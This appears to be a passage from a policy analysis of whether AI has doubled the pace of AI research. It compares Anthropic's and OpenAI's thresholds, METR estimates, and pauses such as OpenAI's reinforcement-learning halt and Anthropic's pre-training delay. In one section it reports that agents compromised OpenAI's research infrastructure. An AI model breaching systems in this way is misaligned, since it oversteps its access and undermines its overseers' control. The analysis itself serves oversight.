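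If AI alone has to double the pace, as the April wording suggests, METR's central estimate is too low. With AI still causing 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 to 2.4 times the earlier pace. The July policy only requires automation to account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% surely qualifies. The same two METR numbers could therefore meet the July threshold but miss the April one.

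The baseline also matters. Anthropic compares its current pace with two baselines: the fastest extended progress it made without much help from AI, and the progress it would expect today without that help. Cotra uses the first. The threshold is harder to reach with the second if other causes, such as hiring, would have sped up progress anyway. With logarithmic shares, those causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.15 times the old rate. Doubling that would require a pace of 2.3 times the old rate, so an observed pace of 2 times would fall short.

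The 2025 policy used an older baseline, the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year over that period, so doubling the pace would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. Anthropic's models now gain 29 points a year on the capability index, which corresponds to 84-fold growth under the conversion used earlier. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 1.25 times the 2018–2024 pace. The conversion is rough, but it would have to be far off for the current gain to equal 1,000-fold growth: each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute would have to add about 4.2 points to the index instead of 6.5.

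| Reading of the test | Speedup | Doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate, with AI as a substantial cause | 2 | Yes |
| AI's contribution alone | 1.7 to 1.8 | No |
| Trend in Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 | Not quite |
| The same trend with other companies' models included | 1.4 | No |
| Current trend compared with 2018 to early 2024 | About 1.25 | No |
| Anthropic's own expectations | Not public | Yes, according to Anthropic |

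METR's range is too wide for better arithmetic to establish whether a doubling has occurred. A company could still make the test usable by deciding beforehand how sure it must be to act. A rule to act once the chance of a doubling passes 20% might have triggered in July, if Anthropic had shared METR's later view that a crossing by then was plausible. A rule requiring 90% confidence might not have triggered even in December. The level chosen should depend on the action, since a company can tolerate a false alarm that leads to an extra review, but not one that leads to a six-month halt.

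### Why a doubling may come too late

Kwa's objection to a doubling test is that growth in compute doesn't count towards it. Compute is currently tripling each year. Under Greenblatt's formula, three times as much compute for experiments makes research 1.6 times as fast even if researchers work no faster. Suppose compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. When AI's own contribution finally reaches 2, research would be going about five times as fast:

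3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 2.0 × 2.55 = 5.1

Kwa also thinks an uplift of that size would practically require AI to do more than 90% of coding. If so, the test would detect AI-driven research only after it had become normal practice.

The figure of 5.1 does not account for ideas getting harder to find. Compute also grew fast before coding agents existed, and much of that growth went into sustaining the old pace. Some of the extra 2.55 would also go into sustaining that pace, so models would not improve five times as fast. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because safeguards have to keep up with how fast models improve, whatever the cause, and a company could fall behind while AI's share of the speedup was still below the threshold.

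METR raised a similar problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the report had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage.

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 would give only about five months of extra warning if AI's contribution to the pace doubles every year, and two and a half months if it doubles every six months. A speedup of 1.5 is also harder to distinguish from no speedup, given that METR's analysis of Anthropic's index produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions.

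### Earlier signals and their false alarms

Other signals could trigger action sooner because they measure what agents can do before their work reaches a finished model. But agents can become more capable without speeding up AI development, and measures of progress can rise for reasons unrelated to agents.

A threshold based only on the overall pace of AI progress would nearly have set off a false alarm of the second kind after April 2024, when scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster. Coding agents were not yet doing much of the work. METR's time horizons also began to grow 40% faster that October. Requiring evidence that AI caused the acceleration prevents this mistake, but gathering that evidence takes time, and companies hold most of it.

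Time horizons are easy to turn into a threshold, such as 40 hours, a normal working week. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. Even if 40 hours were the right threshold, it could therefore trigger action many months too early or too late. A more important problem is that models can reach a long horizon on self-contained tasks while remaining poor at choosing experiments, in which case action would be premature.

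Autonomy levels measure the work more directly. Anthropic's August figure of 26% would have crossed a threshold set at AI leading a quarter of the research, about three months before the company's own determination. However, the same data could give 15% or 41% under different weights, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could look for weights that kept it there. The first sustained work at the highest level, with little or no human involvement, would be harder to dismiss. But by then, progress might already have sped up enormously with people still approving every task.

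In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern milestone seems close to OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, since both describe AI as an assistant to researchers. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say how the milestone relates to the threshold or attach any safety measure to either goal. The intern milestone would probably be premature as a trigger for action, because more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved human intervention.

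Companies also have reason to interpret a goal generously, so that they can announce they have met it, and a tripwire strictly, so that they don't have to restrict themselves. OpenAI could use the same definition for both purposes, but an outside evaluator should then decide whether it has been met.

Early signals are most useful when the response takes little enough effort that false alarms are tolerable. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, a small effort for a company of that size. A company could start such a review whenever one early signal crosses a threshold, and restrict training only when several independent measures agree.

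### Pauses, waits and where the compute went

The largest pause so far was a response to a security breach, not to a threshold for AI-driven research. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that runs code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

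The response was quick because an intrusion is easier to recognise than a change in the pace of research, and because OpenAI had a clear remedy, which was to secure the systems and test them before restarting. A company that finds its research has doubled in speed has no comparable fault to repair, so it needs to decide in advance what would allow it to resume.

In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model. This freed about 15% of the chips in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

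How much this slowed research depends on the value of the replacement experiments. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute gives a rough idea, treating this work as if it were all of the company's research:

| Value of replacement experiments | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| As useful as the Astra experiments | 1% slower |
| Half as useful | 4% slower |
| Worthless | 7% slower |

Even the last case is a small slowdown, though the data cover only one week. Whether the shift undermined the restriction depends on what the restriction was for. If the danger comes from one model's hacking skills, giving its chips to weaker models reduces the danger. If the purpose is to allow more time for safety work, the company also has to limit total capabilities research or reserve the freed chips for safety. OpenAI writes that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how best to use compute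 affected by new controls.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

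The 14-day wait avoids the measurement problem because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not research has sped up. It gives staff time to test a model before researchers use it to help build its successor. It would probably slow research only slightly. If a new model arrives every 60 days, capabilities researchers spend almost a quarter of their time without the latest one. If each new model also raises researcher uplift by 30%, Greenblatt's exponent for labour implies that research would be about 3% slower on average.

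The delay to pre-training may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because research continues during the wait. At the old rate, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the training run would start six weeks later with methods about 14% more efficient. At the 25-fold annual rate that METR's index trend could imply, the methods would be about 45% more efficient. Anthropic can also use the chips reserved for the large run to test more ideas. It would have to hold back capabilities research as well as the training run to postpone dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks.
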